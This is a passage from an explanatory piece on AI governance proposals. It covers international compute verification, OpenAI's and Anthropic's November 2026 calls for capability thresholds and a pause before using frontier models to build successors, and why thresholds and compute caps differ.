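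An international system would need more surveillance, including inspections of data centres and checks on researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and they suggest narrow legal powers, joint control by several countries and public reporting as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close will find this comparison much less persuasive.

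### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders proposed in November 2026

In late November 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on capabilities rather than compute. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not specify an initial level. Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

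Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He supported slowing down but rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. He did not propose specific values for the thresholds.

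Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build its successors. The AI Futures Project has suggested a similar rule with a nine-month delay. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day version and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.

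A capability threshold has one clear advantage over both kinds of compute cap: better algorithms don't loosen it. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settled on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the computation in advance.
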